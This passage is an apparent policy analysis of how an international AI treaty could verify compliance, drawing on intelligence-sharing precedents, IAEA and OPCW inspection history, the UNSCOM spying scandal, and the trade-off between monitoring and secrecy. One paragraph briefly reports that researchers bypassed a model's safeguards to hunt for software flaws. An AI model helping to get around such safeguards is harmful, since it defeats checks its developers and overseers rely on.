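The closest known sharing arrangement is the UKUSA agreement, which Britain and the United States signed in March 1946 after working together on enemy codes during the Second World War. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next decade, and the group became known as the Five Eyes. Under the 1946 text, which the two governments published in 2010, each side shared intelligence from foreign communications by default and needed the other's agreement to exclude anything. Neither side could make its own arrangements with third countries on the subject.

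An AI treaty between rivals could copy the Five Eyes' procedures, but it could not reproduce the conditions that made them work. The Five Eyes services have had decades to build common security rules, and they mostly worry about the same adversaries. An American analyst does not usually have to ask whether Australia invented a report to harm the United States.

A government that receives intelligence often can't check it, and the government that supplies it can't be sure where it will end up. Either side may cheat by withholding, distorting or leaking information. In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh argues that trust can overcome this problem, and that without it a powerful state can sometimes do so by supervising its weaker partner's intelligence service. The United States and China do not trust each other, and neither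 would let the other supervise its intelligence services.

Rivals sometimes share intelligence when they have a common enemy. In 1979 the Iranian revolution deprived the United States of the listening posts it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests. China then agreed to host replacements in Xinjiang, where Chinese staff operated American equipment and both governments received the data.

That cooperation was directed at the Soviet Union. Similarly, American and Chinese services would probably find it easier to share evidence about smugglers, private groups and countries outside an AI treaty than about each other. Both drafts encourage but don't require countries to cooperate against dangerous AI work in non-member states. If the United States suspected China of cheating, it would have to expect that any evidence it gave the CTB would help China find the source, so it would probably reveal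 as little as it could.

### Security services and AI policy in 2026

US intelligence officials gained a larger role in AI policy during 2026. Jay Clayton, whose main job is coordinating the country's intelligence agencies, leads the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders, from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

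This arrangement could help with verification, because Clayton can compare what American companies report with what the agencies learn abroad. But the Force would be an awkward national authority under a treaty, because one of its tasks is to keep the United States ahead in superintelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Other governments would hesitate to send sensitive material to an office with that aim and a spy chief in charge. The State Department, which already handles chemical weapons declarations, would be a better choice.

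On 22 June the Five Eyes countries also issued a joint warning about frontier AI, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). Four of its six signatories head the national cyber security centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, each of which is part of its country's signals intelligence agency. Of the other two, one is from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and one is from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body.

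The Five Eyes intelligence agencies expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months. Their statement gives mostly familiar advice, such as installing security updates faster and replacing old systems, and Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) describes it as light on details. The statement shows that agencies which share secrets every day can agree on a public position about AI. But it contains no intelligence about who is training which models, and the signatories did not promise to exchange any.

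Ten days earlier, the US had shown that a close alliance can give little protection. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

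ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* traces the controls to researchers at Amazon, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws. Anthropic replied that most of its other models could find the same flaw. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

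The order made no exception for allies. It covered partner countries' cyber defenders and foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The NSA also reportedly lost access to Mythos, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter within a week asking the government to reverse the decision, and that allied governments' reactions were mixed.

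The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had blocked most uses of the technique that Amazon found, and it agreed to give the US government earlier access to models that could affect national security and to share information about misuse. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Newsday reported that access to Mythos 5 returned only for selected US-based organisations approved by the federal government, although Anthropic hoped to add foreign users later.

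Allies therefore got the safer model back within three weeks but had to wait for the more powerful one. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that in September Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar American organisations did. That was Anthropic's decision, but it added to fears that American developers were becoming protectionist.

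A University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. An AI treaty would need such a guarantee for the international body. If the CTB's analysts used an American model to search satellite images for hidden data centres, a similar order could cut off their access overnight.

US export law could also hinder the inspections. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. The draft agreement would have Chinese inspectors read the code for larger training runs in American data centres. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department made an exception, a company might need an export licence before letting them in.

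## How an international body would test intelligence and act on it

If the American warning about a warehouse with 2,000 hidden chips got through all four steps, it would reach the international body as a short claim with most of the evidence removed. The Information Consolidation division would have to judge how credible it was, and the Executive Council would have to decide whether to send inspectors. Nobody has tried the procedure the MIRI drafts propose for this. But the IAEA has been checking governments' intelligence about secret nuclear work since the early 1990s, and its record shows where such a procedure could fail.

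### From a tip to an inspection

The division would start with its own files. It could look up the warehouse in the country's chip register, search the transfer notices for nearby deliveries, and check the supplier records. If 2,200 H100s are missing from that country, a report of about 2,000 in one building becomes much more believable. If none are missing, either the chips were smuggled or the tip is wrong. Staff could also buy commercial satellite pictures and check them for new cooling equipment. The drafts leave these details open and require only that the division be ready to receive and protect information, and that the council consider the division's analysis.

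The next step would be to ask the accused government. Under both drafts, a country with a concern notifies that government, the council and the body's director-general. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days, and they think even 5 may prove too long. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the council can order more documents or hold closed technical sessions.

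Specific questions would be more useful than general ones. "Do you have a secret data centre?" could be answered with a simple no. If the body instead asked for the warehouse's electricity bills, its owner's name and the date of the cooling work, staff could compare the answers with the records of the power company and the installer, and any false answer they found would also be evidence.

However, asking also warns the cheater. In five days, a cluster of 2,000 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic could get most of the way to the 10^24 limit, or its owner could move the chips out by truck. A government that suspects a secret training run should therefore request a challenge inspection without asking first. Both drafts seem to allow this, because they let any country request an inspection directly when there is "credible information about dangerous AI activities".

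Once the council calls for an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles as they leave. This would make it hard to remove the chips, since 2,000 H100s fill 250 standard servers of about 130 kilograms each, more than 30 tonnes in all. But someone could send the trained model over a network or delete the training logs in minutes. The drafts should let monitors watch the site's network connections as well as its gates.

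The 24-hour deadline starts only after the council decides, and neither draft sets a deadline for that decision. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, although lists agreed in advance should prevent most disputes over who is chosen.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft treaty | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Council's role | May stop an inspection within 12 hours | Must approve it | Must approve it |
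| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | A majority of 15 to approve it | United States and China must both approve |
| Access to the site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country | 24 hours after the council's call | 24 hours after the council's call |
| Yearly limit per country | None | 20 | 20 |

### Who could block an inspection

Under the chemical weapons rules, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it, so an accuser needs only a minority of the council on its side. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) notes that neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

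The MIRI drafts reverse the rule, so no inspection takes place if the council is undecided. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, no council member would have a veto. An inspection in China could go ahead even if China and Russia both voted against it. But the accuser would have to win over members that might depend on China for trade. The text is also unclear about how many votes the accuser would need. Article X requires a majority of the council, which suggests eight votes, while Article III requires "a majority" with at least ten members present, which could mean six.

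Under the draft agreement's consensus rule, the United States and China could each block any inspection in their own territory or an ally's. The procedure would work well for inspecting a warehouse in a country that neither wanted to protect, but it would be weakest in the two countries most able to train a dangerous model.

A good argument for the veto is that neither government is likely to sign a treaty that lets other countries vote to send foreigners into its military data centres, and without their signatures there would be no inspections. Scher and colleagues also expect each side to rely mainly on its own intelligence.

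The veto becomes dangerous, though, when combined with Article XII of the same draft. That article would let a country with "credible evidence" of forbidden work take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in urgent cases, the country would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions. If China blocked an inspection of a suspected site, the United States would lose its best chance of learning that its suspicion was wrong, but would keep its right to act on the suspicion. The council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States could veto any finding against itself.

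### When two tips are really one

The council would rarely have proof, so the division would need a way to judge how much each tip adds. For example, 20 of 1,000 suspicious buildings, or 2%, might contain hidden clusters. If a source names half of the buildings with clusters but also wrongly names 5% of those without, it is ten times as likely to name a given building with a cluster as one without. It would name 10 buildings with clusters and 49 without, so each named building would have a 10 in 59, or 17%, chance of containing one.

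A second source that is equally accurate and completely independent would name about 5 of the same 10 guilty buildings, but only about 2.5 of the 49 innocent ones. A building that both sources name has a 67% chance of being guilty. If both tips came from the same informant, the chance would still be 17%.

The division often won't know whether two tips share a source. The table shows how much that doubt matters, assuming that tips with a common source always arrive together.

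| Chance that both tips come from one source | Chance of a violation after two tips |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 17% |

Even a 10% chance that two tips share a source removes much of the second tip's value. Independent sources rarely make the same mistake, so when two tips wrongly implicate the same building, the most likely explanation is that one copied the other.

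Security services remove information about their sources before they share a report, so the international body may not be able to tell when two reports come from the same source. The American and British reports on the warehouse might both come from the same cooling engineer, and originator control could stop either government from saying so. One solution would be to give each source a code number. If both governments used the same number for the engineer, the division could count the two reports as one without learning who the engineer was. It should also look for a different kind of evidence, such as a gap in chip sales, which is unlikely to come from the same person.

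How certain the council needs to be depends on what it plans to do. A 17% chance could well justify an inspection. Twenty inspections at that rate would find three or four hidden clusters, and the innocent owners would lose some time and privacy. But a 67% chance would be far too low for a military strike, because one strike in three would hit a building with no hidden cluster. The drafts use almost the same words for both, "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for a strike. They should set a much higher standard for force.

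These percentages also depend on the starting guess. If only 0.2% of suspicious buildings housed a treaty violation, two independent tips about a building would raise the chance that it housed one to 17%.

### North Korea's buried waste

The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not using them for weapons. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 but did not bring an inspection agreement into force until April 1992. That May it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods.

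IAEA inspectors took samples and found that the plutonium and waste North Korea had declared did not match. The samples also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but they could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. Hans Blix, the agency's head, described these findings to the UN Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993).

The agency then learned from intelligence where to look. Blix said only that the information came from a third party, but the satellite pictures were American. Two IAEA officials had visited one suspicious building in September 1992. Their hosts told them it had a single storey, and they saw military equipment inside. Pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, later hidden by landscaping, with a layout suited to nuclear waste. Other pictures showed that someone had covered a second site with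 earth, erased the road to it and planted trees.

The agency wanted to find waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. By Blix's figures, a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. AI inspectors would likewise look for chips and cooling equipment, which are harder to hide than a trained model that fits on a few disks.

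The IAEA first asked for an informal visit. On 9 February 1993 it demanded a special inspection, which it had never done for an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military. Blix's staff showed the satellite pictures to the agency's governing board in a closed session. According to an account published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, this was the first presentation of its kind in the agency's history. The board supported the demand without a vote.

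North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the board reported the country to the Security Council. The inspectors never got into either site, according to 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023). The IAEA reported that in March 1994 North Korea also stopped inspectors from completing agreed work at the declared plutonium plant. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

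The IAEA tested the intelligence well. The United States could in theory have altered a photograph, but it could not have changed the chemistry of samples that IAEA inspectors had collected themselves. These two independent kinds of evidence both pointed to hidden nuclear waste. The effort failed afterwards because nobody could make North Korea give inspectors access to the suspected sites.

The IAEA took 51 days after making its formal demand to bring the matter to the Security Council. In that time, a cluster of 2,000 H100s could finish three prohibited training runs.

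The September visit also shows that an inspection can achieve little without good information. The officials were in the right building but missed the lower storey. A team looking for hidden chips should know beforehand how much power the site draws and where the cables run.

### Forged letters about uranium

In the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain accused Iraq of seeking uranium in Africa. The IAEA asked for the evidence, and in early February 2003 the United States gave it copies of letters that appeared to show a deal with Niger.

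IAEA staff compared the letters' form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. They soon found mistakes that an internet search could expose. A letter dated October 2000, for example, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed, but the invasion still began 13 days later.

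The agency could detect the forgery because it had the letters. If Washington had sent only an edited summary, such as "Iraq agreed to buy uranium from Niger", the agency would have had no signature to check. An AI treaty should therefore require a government to show the division any document an accusation depends on, even if only a few cleared staff could read it.

The case also shows that tips can be less independent than they look. The United States had received reports about the deal from a foreign intelligence service since 2001, but the CIA later withdrew some of them because they appeared to rest on the same forgeries. Britain maintained that it had separate intelligence, but the IAEA could not test it because it had come from another country's service and Britain did not feel free to pass it on.

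Forgers would make fewer mistakes now, because an AI model can write a convincing invoice for 2,000 chips, with the right names and dates, in seconds. The division would have to check the invoice number with the seller, since it could learn very little from a document's appearance.

### A reactor the inspectors never saw

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israel had obtained photographs from inside it months earlier and had shown them to the United States. Neither government told the IAEA until 24 April 2008, almost eight months after the attack, when the United States shared its evidence that the building was a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, criticised both the delay and the bombing.

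By then, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria would not let the inspectors return to the site or visit three others that might have been connected to it. The agency could have demanded a special inspection but never did.

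The International Atomic Energy Agency had to assess the building in Syria mostly from old pictures, the building's dimensions and its supply of cooling water. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board voted 17 to 6 that June to report Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

Israel had a strong reason not to warn the IAEA, because a warning could have alerted Syria, which might have moved equipment or strengthened its air defences. Any government planning an attack will have a similar reason, so an AI treaty that permits attacks would discourage some of the intelligence sharing it depends on. Under Article XII of the drafts, a country that attacks a data centre must publicly explain its purpose and identify the activities and assets it is targeting. The drafts should also require it to give the international body its evidence,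 before the attack if possible. Inspectors would learn even less from a burned-out data centre than from the ruins in Syria, because the fire could destroy the only records of what the chips had been computing.

### A thousand pages about Iran

In 2005 the United States began showing the IAEA a large collection of documents about Iran, reportedly copied from a laptop that an informant had smuggled out. The documents described work on uranium processing, high explosives and a missile warhead that could carry a nuclear bomb. The agency called this work the "alleged studies".

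Iran rejected the documents as forgeries, including in a 2008 reply of more than 100 pages. The IAEA could not give Iran copies of everything because some governments that had supplied material would not allow it. The agency complained that this made detailed discussion harder. The restriction also gave Iran a reasonable excuse for not answering.

The IAEA described how it checked intelligence on Iran in a November 2011 report. The file ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, videos and engineering drawings. It contained the kind of routine correspondence that a real programme produces and that would be tedious to forge. Agency staff asked the United States about the forensic tests it had done and where the documents came from. More than ten other countries had supplied information on purchases, travel and payments. The agency also conducted its own interviews, including with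 members of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran, and judged the information credible overall.

In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003. It found that some work continued later but did not go beyond studies and acquiring certain skills. The IAEA's board then closed the file, about ten years after the first documents arrived.

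The IAEA's process is probably the best model for testing a large file, because the agency compared the file with several different kinds of records. The ten countries' reports may have overlapped, but records of a bank payment and a traveller's itinerary are unlikely to come from the same laptop. But the process was far too slow for an AI treaty. Investigators could use the same methods to establish what a country had done, though the council would need to decide whether to inspect long before they finished.

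Some of the intelligence on Iran also damaged the IAEA's reputation. In November 2012 someone leaked a graph to the Associated Press that supposedly showed Iranian calculations of a nuclear explosion, and physicists found a large error in it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) wrote that information from third parties had become central to the agency's work since the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and warned that the agency would lose credibility if it did not vet this material rigorously.

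### What persuades governments to share

In three of these four cases, the intelligence arrived late or with restrictions on its use. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson offer an explanation in *Secrets in Global Governance*. A government that knows about a violation often wants to expose it, because others may then help to punish or stop the violator. But exposure can also show the violator, and everyone else under surveillance, how to avoid detection in future. Carnegie and Carson call this conflict a disclosure dilemma. It arises only when the government expects exposure to bring both a benefit and a cost.

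Disclosing intelligence can do serious harm. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian forces went back to dig up the bodies and scatter the evidence. Carnegie and Carson also quote a 1963 memo in which the CIA's director wrote that public disclosures about the Cuban missile crisis had impaired American intelligence collection. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicising this would help other countries to act, but they kept it secret.

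An international body can examine a government's evidence privately and publish only its conclusion, so the government does not have to choose between staying silent and making its intelligence public. After the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia introduced rules to protect confidential information, the United States supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict senior leaders, including Slobodan Milošević.

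Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea with data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The result is plausible, but better protection of intelligence may not fully explain it. The IAEA's reforms began around the end of the Cold War, soon after inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden programme, and both events gave governments other reasons to cooperate.

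Even when their intelligence would be well protected, governments may share it selectively, and may hide even a rival's violation. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity about cheating can weaken a treaty because it shows other countries how common cheating is. Governments that enforce the rules therefore publicise violations selectively. If the United States found three small countries hiding chips, it might deal with them quietly so that a fourth did not conclude that everyone was doing it.

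This research supports giving an AI treaty a body that can keep secrets from the country under suspicion. The draft agreement would allow this only when the suspect was a country other than the United States or China, because those two governments would see everything the CTB received.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most generous inspection rule of the treaties discussed here. But OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had used it to request a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Countries have had many suspicions in that time. By 2002, for example, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had never asked for an inspection there.

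Tucker's report on a workshop of 28 experts that year gives three main reasons. A request is a public accusation, which harms diplomatic relations. It may also expose the intelligence behind it, because the accuser has to name a site and explain the concern. The accused country could also retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's sites.

A government also has to consider what happens if inspectors find nothing. The experts thought that a cheating government would almost certainly refuse entry to a building full of chemical weapons, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. Inspectors who did get in could expect to find suspicious details at best, and people might then treat the lack of proof as evidence of innocence. The experts recommended that the accuser explain from the start that an inspection is meant to clarify a concern. They also worried that the procedure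 would stop deterring cheating if nobody used it, and nobody has used it in the 24 years since.

Governments have also used special OPCW missions to respond to specific concerns in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. These missions are easier to arrange when the host country wants help, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, and are less suited to surprising a government that is hiding something.

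The United States, Britain and France bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in Syria in April 2018, a week after an attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. Syria might well have obstructed it, but a refusal would have strengthened the case against Syria, and an inspection could have tested the intelligence about one target that the article considers questionable.

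Practical problems would have slowed the inspectors too. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies the team could use. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* reports that the organisation also lacked a quarter of its $91 million annual budget in November 2026 and planned to pause its operational activities in December.

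An AI body would have some advantages, because under both drafts its inspectors would already be working at declared data centres, and a team might only need to drive to the suspected site. But the inspectors would need different skills. Most of their work would be forensic computing, a field in which the OPCW did not recruit experts in 2002.

The chemical weapons record suggests that easy voting rules are not enough, because governments must also be willing to request inspections. The MIRI drafts would face the same reluctance and make the vote harder to win. The danger of superintelligence might make governments bolder, but the danger of chemical weapons does not seem to have done so.

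Nuclear arms treaties offer a better model. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's declared bases. Neither needed to make an accusation or win a vote before inspecting, and together they carried out more than 300 inspections. An AI agreement could give the United States and China ten inspections each per year on the other's territory, including at undeclared sites, and keep the consensus rule for other cases. Both governments would find this harder to accept than inspections of declared bases, but a fixed number would limit what they had to expose.

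A quota would also help protect intelligence sources. If the United States used all ten inspections every year and chose seven of the sites at random, China could not easily tell which three were based on tips.

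## Who may see the information, and how secrets would be protected

Inspectors who check a data centre for banned training would also see things that have nothing to do with the treaty. To rule out a switch to 8-bit arithmetic, they might have to read the training code, which can contain methods that a company spent years developing. Nearby servers might hold hospital records or run software for the army. Even the chip register would be sensitive, because a rival's air force could use it to locate every large cluster.

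Scher and colleagues partly welcome this last effect. They want countries to gather their chips at a few declared sites so that other governments can monitor the chips more easily and disable them if a country breaks the agreement. Military leaders in the host country would be less supportive.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. Monitoring has to be close enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting the information, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the deal. If even the least monitoring that deters cheating reveals too much, no deal is possible.

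A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a country that cheats has a 10% chance each month of completing a secret weapon worth 50 to it, and the work costs 1 a month. The expected gain from a month of cheating is then 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Keeping the deal is worth 10, and the country loses that if it completes the weapon or if inspectors detect the work. If inspectors have a chance p of detecting unfinished work each month, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9p). Cheating stops being worthwhile when p reaches about 33%. If the weapon were worth 100, p would have to reach about 89%.

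Suppose the rival would also learn where to strike from inspections with a detection rate above 50%. A deal on the first weapon is still possible with a detection rate between 33% and 50%, but a deal on the second is not. An AI treaty would probably resemble the second case, because a hidden cluster can finish a banned training run in days and governments may see the result as decisive.

In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing useful to the rival, because a country could then open itself up completely. This result is too simple, since the model treats inspections as almost free and leaves out domestic politics. But there is good historical evidence for the basic conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily count ships that took years to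 build in the open. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. The head of its navy worried about showing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict is worst when the activity being limited looks like a civilian one and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Both are true of AI. From outside, training looks much like ordinary chatbot use, and one data centre may serve thousands of businesses as well as a defence ministry. Governments also want to limit military technology without losing its civilian uses, a related difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*.

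Inspecting an AI model also carries a risk that measuring a missile's length doesn't, because an inspector who copies the model's weights has the model itself. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

The MIRI drafts would reduce this danger somewhat. New models would have to be smaller than many that already exist, and under the draft agreement the larger legal training runs could use only whitelisted techniques. The most valuable assets at a facility would often be models trained before the treaty, which companies could keep running.

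### Two rules for access

The two drafts give very different answers to the question of who may see what.

| Information | Draft treaty | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a legal training run | The ISIA only | The CTB, the United States and China |
| Evidence that a declared run broke the rules | All members, in enough detail to judge | The CTB, the United States and China |
| Results of a challenge inspection | The Executive Council, relevant facts only | The United States and China, under conflicting rules |

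Suppose a French company plans a legal run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only ISIA staff would normally see its code and data, so the company would mainly worry about leaks. Under the draft agreement, inspectors from the United States and China, where most of the company's strongest competitors are based, would read the code, and both governments would receive the report.

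The company would presumably still have to report the run under French law. But it could answer questions as briefly as possible, or ask France to classify its data centre as sensitive, which could give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues included that option mainly for military and intelligence sites, and they recognise that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

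Both drafts would also make countries hand over copies of a model on request, including the finished version. Under the draft agreement, the CTB could not withhold "any other information relevant to compliance" from Washington and Beijing. Read literally, this would let the Chinese government obtain an American company's new model through the treaty, and the American government obtain a Chinese company's. That is probably unintended, because inspectors may not carry data out of the building. After a challenge inspection, they are also supposed to pass on only what is relevant, which is hard to reconcile with a CTB that filters nothing.

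The rule would also discourage third countries from sharing intelligence with the CTB. If India found evidence of a hidden cluster in China, it would do better to tell Washington privately, and the CTB might never hear about it.

The United States and China would insist on checking each other's compliance themselves, but they could do so without receiving copies of the code. Their experts could read the French company's code in a locked room at the site, and the CTB could send both governments its findings, such as the FLOP total, the dates and the number format.

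The draft treaty's rule of telling every member about a violation would let them all judge the evidence and make it harder for powerful countries to cover up a case. But if the violator had discovered a much more efficient way to train models, a detailed report could spread the method around the world. The treaty should limit these reports to facts such as the amount of computation and the chips involved, and leave out the code.

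### How UNSCOM became a cover for spying

Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent monitor could avoid the conflict by revealing only whether a country was complying. But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and neither could be allowed to infiltrate it. The UN Special Commission in Iraq (UNSCOM) did not meet these conditions.

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent and paid for most of its staff, according to the United Nations (2000). Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led the commission until 1997, wrote in a 2002 Carnegie Endowment report that more than 30 governments supplied intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly. American U-2 planes photographed Iraq for the commission, which had only two people to interpret the pictures and relied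 on Israeli specialists for help.

There were early signs of trouble. In 1991 American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington, and Ekeus put a stop to it.

Iraq often moved banned equipment before inspectors arrived, so in 1996 UNSCOM started listening to the radio messages of the units hiding it. Time reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, persuaded Israel to provide scanners, which inspectors carried in backpacks. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings.

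In 1998 an American device took over. It sent the messages by satellite to the NSA, which returned only some to UNSCOM, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*. The units that guarded Iraq's weapons secrets also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States wanted to overthrow. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that the information helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes that December. CBS News reported that the White House denied using intelligence gathered for UNSCOM to bring down the Iraqi government.

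UNSCOM's leaders knew about that operation, even if they could not control what the United States did with the results. Gellman (1999) revealed in the Washington Post a second operation that they had not known about. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors originally drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the commission began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to pick up Iraqi military communications. These were useful to American war planners but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons.

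American officials had considered the danger of discrediting international inspections and wrongly decided that discovery was unlikely. Some of UNSCOM's own technicians noticed strange transmissions, and so did an Iranian agent in Baghdad. Britain intercepted the agent's message to Tehran and asked the NSA to explain, but got no answer.

When the story came out, Ekeus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart. His successor, Richard Butler, told associates that if it was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". The State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story.

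The spying did not end the inspections by itself. Iraq blocked weapons inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM's staff left in December, shortly before the air strikes. The main press reports of spying appeared between January and March 1999, and they gave Iraq evidence for a complaint it had made for years. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after they had left.

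Opinions differ on how much the spying harmed UNSCOM. In the Carnegie Endowment report, Ekeus mentions only "some harm" to its credibility from clumsy attempts to misuse its listening operation. In the same report, Joseph Cirincione thinks UNSCOM's closeness to Washington and the reported espionage lost it the Council's support and brought about its end. He may overstate the effect, since the Council was already badly divided over Iraq, but the scandal made UNSCOM very hard to defend.

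A UN panel recommended hiring inspectors directly wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, followed that advice, and the UN Charter barred UNMOVIC's staff from taking instructions from any government. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but could expect none in return, according to the British Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*.

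If information flows only to the inspectors, intelligence services don't learn whether their tips were useful, and Ekeus argues that they need to know this to judge their sources. An AI body could give that feedback privately and briefly, for example by telling the United States that inspectors had found about 1,900 chips where it had predicted 2,000. Ekeus also found that governments would only share information about companies that had supplied Iraq if UNSCOM kept it from every other government, including allies. Countries would probably want the same promise for information about their chip dealers.

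The draft agreement would send all the information collected back to the two most powerful members, the United States and China, which is the opposite of what UNMOVIC did. Those two would at least be exposed to each other, which might restrain them both. A third country would be in a position more like Iraq's, with foreign inspectors in its data centres and no right to see what they reported about anyone else.

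The Iraqi case also shows how easily governments can misread a refusal. Saddam's Special Security Office both concealed weapons work and protected him personally, so inspectors who investigated it would have learned how to get past his bodyguards. Coe and Vaynman cite recordings of Saddam's officials discussing that danger. Many people in Washington took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it was still hiding weapons, when it had none. The research that Coe and Vaynman rely on found no evidence for an older theory that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he had them. If China kept inspectors out of a military data centre, the United States would likewise struggle to tell whether China was hiding a banned training run or something the treaty allowed.

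### Rules for inspectors

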